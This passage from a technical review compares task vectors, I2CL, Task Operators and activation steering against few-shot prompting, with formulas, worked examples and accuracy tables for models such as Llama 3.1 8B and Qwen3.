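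Most of this evidence suggests that a vector extracted without training selects something the model can already do. The failures on two-way tasks such as case swapping also suggest this. When a method does learn a new mapping, training on labels is the more likely source.

### Adding more demonstrations

In Li and colleagues' tests, few-shot accuracy peaked at around five examples. I2CL could use hundreds or thousands without losing accuracy, and it overtook few-shot prompting with a modest number of examples. The context vectors should settle fairly quickly, so much of the benefit probably comes from having more labelled data for calibration. Calibration also takes longer with more examples. If it typically takes one to two minutes for 10 to 30 examples and the time grows in proportion, 1,000 examples would take between half an hour and three hours.

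Task vectors gain much less from extra demonstrations. In Llama 3.1 8B, they improved only slightly at capitalising and reversing lists, and they stayed far behind few-shot prompting. This fits the conjecture that a task vector works like one blended demonstration, since blending in more examples would still produce a single demonstration.

Task Operator can lose accuracy with many demonstrations because its scaling factor $w$, the share of a head's attention that falls outside the demonstrations, approaches zero. If eight demonstrations have a total attention weight of 4 and everything else has a total weight of 1, $w$ is 0.2. With 64 similar demonstrations, their total weight rises to 32 and $w$ falls to 0.03, so the head's output comes almost entirely from the demonstrations.

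This need not cause trouble in a real few-shot run, because the head can attend to different demonstrations for different queries. Task Operator, however, stores only the average of what the head retrieved. When $w$ is near zero, it replaces the head's output with nearly the same vector for every query, and so loses the query dependence that gave it an advantage over fixed vectors.

Averaging operators from batches of eight demonstrations keeps $w$ at its eight-example level. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* also tries a normalised version, which uses all $K$ demonstrations at once but scales their total weight $Z_{\mathcal C}$ down to that of $K_0=8$:

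$$\tilde w=\frac{Z'}{Z'+(K_0/K)\,Z_{\mathcal C}},\qquad \tilde b=(1-\tilde w)\,\frac{b}{1-w}$$

Here $Z'$ is the weight outside the demonstrations. In the example with 64 demonstrations, this brings $w$ back to 0.2. The second formula rescales the retrieved value $b$ to match, without changing its direction. The table gives the accuracy of both versions in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | Version | 8 examples | 16 | 32 | 64 |
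|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove repeated letters | Batches of eight | 28.1% | 35.9% | 39.8% | 46.1% |
| Remove repeated letters | Normalised | 28.1% | 38.3% | 42.2% | 51.6% |
| Reverse a list | Batches of eight | 51.6% | 53.1% | 54.7% | 54.7% |
| Reverse a list | Normalised | 51.6% | 61.7% | 53.1% | 43.0% |

Restoring $w$ is evidently not enough for reversal. The normalised version still takes $b$ from the long prompt, where the heads may spread their attention differently than over eight examples. Batching is safer, and it doesn't require all the demonstrations to fit into one prompt.

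### Demonstrations as evidence, steering as a prior

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formula relating a steering vector's strength to the number of examples it can replace. The paper describes a model's behaviour in terms of belief, meaning the probability the model gives to a concept, such as a personality trait, rather than its absence. By Bayes' rule, the log odds after some evidence equal the log odds beforehand plus the weight of the evidence. In this theory, demonstrations supply evidence and a steering vector changes the prior, the odds before any evidence.

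With $N$ demonstrations and steering strength $m$, the probability $p$ of behaviour that fits the concept follows

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The number $b$ is the starting log odds, $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ determine how quickly evidence accumulates. The steering term is linear because the theory assumes that the model represents the concept along one direction. With $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, each further example counts for less than the one before. The concept becomes more likely than its absence at

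$$N^*=\left(-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

For example, let $b=-6$, $a=2$, $\gamma=2$ and $\alpha=0.5$. Without steering, $N^*$ is $(6/2)^2=9$ examples. One unit of steering reduces it to $(4/2)^2=4$.

| Steering strength | No examples | 4 examples | 9 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The same vector adds less than 2 points without examples and 38 points with four examples. A vector that has little effect in a zero-shot prompt can therefore still have a strong effect alongside demonstrations. This may partly explain why Opiełka and colleagues' concept vectors worked only when the prompt already demonstrated the task.

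Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about traits such as narcissism and moral nihilism. The prompts contained up to 128 earlier answers that matched the trait. The steering vector, which they added at a single layer, was the difference between the average activations for answers that matched the trait and for answers that did not. For each trait, they fitted the formula's four constants to average probabilities at 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths.

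The predictions for strengths left out of the fit correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98, and the predicted values of $N^*$ correlated with the measured values at 0.97. Results for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B were similar. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the model already tended to show.

These predictions are easier than they sound, because each test left out at most three neighbouring steering strengths and mostly required interpolating between the rest. The correlation also covers every number of examples, so it could be high even if steering explained only a small part of the variation.

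The formula holds only for moderate steering. Beyond a certain strength, which differed between traits, the answers moved towards an equal split between yes and no, even after many examples. Increasing a vector's strength therefore cannot replace an unlimited number of demonstrations. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

One experiment comes closer to learning a mapping. The model classified the sentiment of financial news from prompts with the three labels permuted, and the steering vector ran from the usual labels to the permuted ones. The model needed many more examples than for the traits, and the formula's predictions correlated with the results at 0.96. This supports the idea that the effects of steering and examples add up, but it doesn't show that the vector alone could produce the permuted labels.

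Bigelow and colleagues also computed steering vectors from prompts that already contained demonstrations. When all vectors were scaled to the same length, these had a weaker effect than a vector computed from a single question, and the researchers could not explain why. A trait vector and a vector that carries the effect of demonstrations may therefore differ in more than strength. The theory also assumes that the model already represents the concept, and Bigelow and colleagues note that no amount of steering will help if it doesn't.

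### Behavioural control and lost capability

A prompt influences an answer only through the context at the start, while steering methods often change the activations at every generated token, which can harm unrelated abilities. In the same paper as their attention-matching theorems, Zhu and Zhu tested whether a brief intervention does less harm. Their method, Prefix Steering, adds an existing steering direction only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four.

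The experiments used two Qwen3 models (1.7B and 14B) and two OLMo 3 models (7B and 32B) on five tasks: refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness, ending a maths solution with a boxed answer, and ending one with a plain-text answer. A judge model checked the behaviour. The measure of general capability was accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, for the first three tasks and accuracy on the maths problems for the other two.

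Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering while preserving more capability. Steering five tokens generally gave stronger control than steering one but preserved somewhat less capability. Full steering still gave the strongest control in some cases. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, but steering was better at refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box mathematical answers by default, which makes an instruction to use plain text harder for them to follow.

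The comparison may be somewhat unfair to full steering. For the additive method, the researchers tried only four strengths, each ten times the one before, and picked the one that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's capability. They would have missed the best strength for full steering if it lay between two of these. The prompts were also only one or two sentences long, such as an instruction to respond politely. *Steer Like the LLM*, a 2026 paper, reports that existing steering methods consistently do worse than prompting, even on simple instructions.

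These experiments steer traits and answer formats rather than replacing demonstrations. They show that a change at one token can affect text generated much later, since the answer format appears only after the reasoning. But demonstrated tasks can also require intervention on the generated tokens. When *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* stopped applying the operator to generated tokens in Qwen3 4B, accuracy fell from 17.2% to 2.3% at removing repeated letters and from 86.2% to 77.3% on GSM8K, while accuracy at translating single words barely changed.

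Harm to a model's general capability matters less when a server adds the vector only to queries for one task. It matters more when a query also includes another task, or when the change is stored in the weights. The closest evidence for these methods is I2CL's transfer test, in which vectors from the wrong data set could lower accuracy below the zero-shot level.

### Using a vector together with the demonstrations

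A vector can supplement the demonstrations instead of replacing them. The table shows Li and colleagues' results for each task when they calibrated I2CL with the demonstrations still in Llama 2 7B's prompt.

| Task | Few-shot | I2CL | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subj (subjectivity) | 52.6% | 73.8% | 89.8% |
| Hate speech | 70.2% | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| TREC (question types) | 77.3% | 78.6% | 83.6% |
| SST-5 (five-grade sentiment) | 41.7% | 39.1% | 44.5% |
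| MR (film reviews) | 93.2% | 87.7% | 93.2% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 94.4% | 87.7% | 93.5% |
| DBPedia (topics) | 96.6% | 90.2% | 95.9% |
| EmoC (emotions) | 75.5% | 63.7% | 73.8% |

Subj accounts for more than two-thirds of the total gain from adding I2CL to few-shot prompting. On the other seven tasks, the combination adds 2.4 points on average, mostly from the hate speech and question type tasks. The large gains come on tasks where I2CL alone roughly matches or beats few-shot prompting, and adding it does not help where it falls well behind. The combination also loses I2CL's savings in memory and computation, so it makes sense only when accuracy matters more than those savings.

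The result on Subj is higher than adding the two methods' effects would suggest. If few-shot prompting and I2CL each shifted the log odds of a correct answer by a fixed amount, as in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, the two together would reach only about 75%. The comparison is rough because the formula describes average probabilities, not accuracy. But the refitted coefficients may have helped the model use information in the examples that it otherwise ignored.
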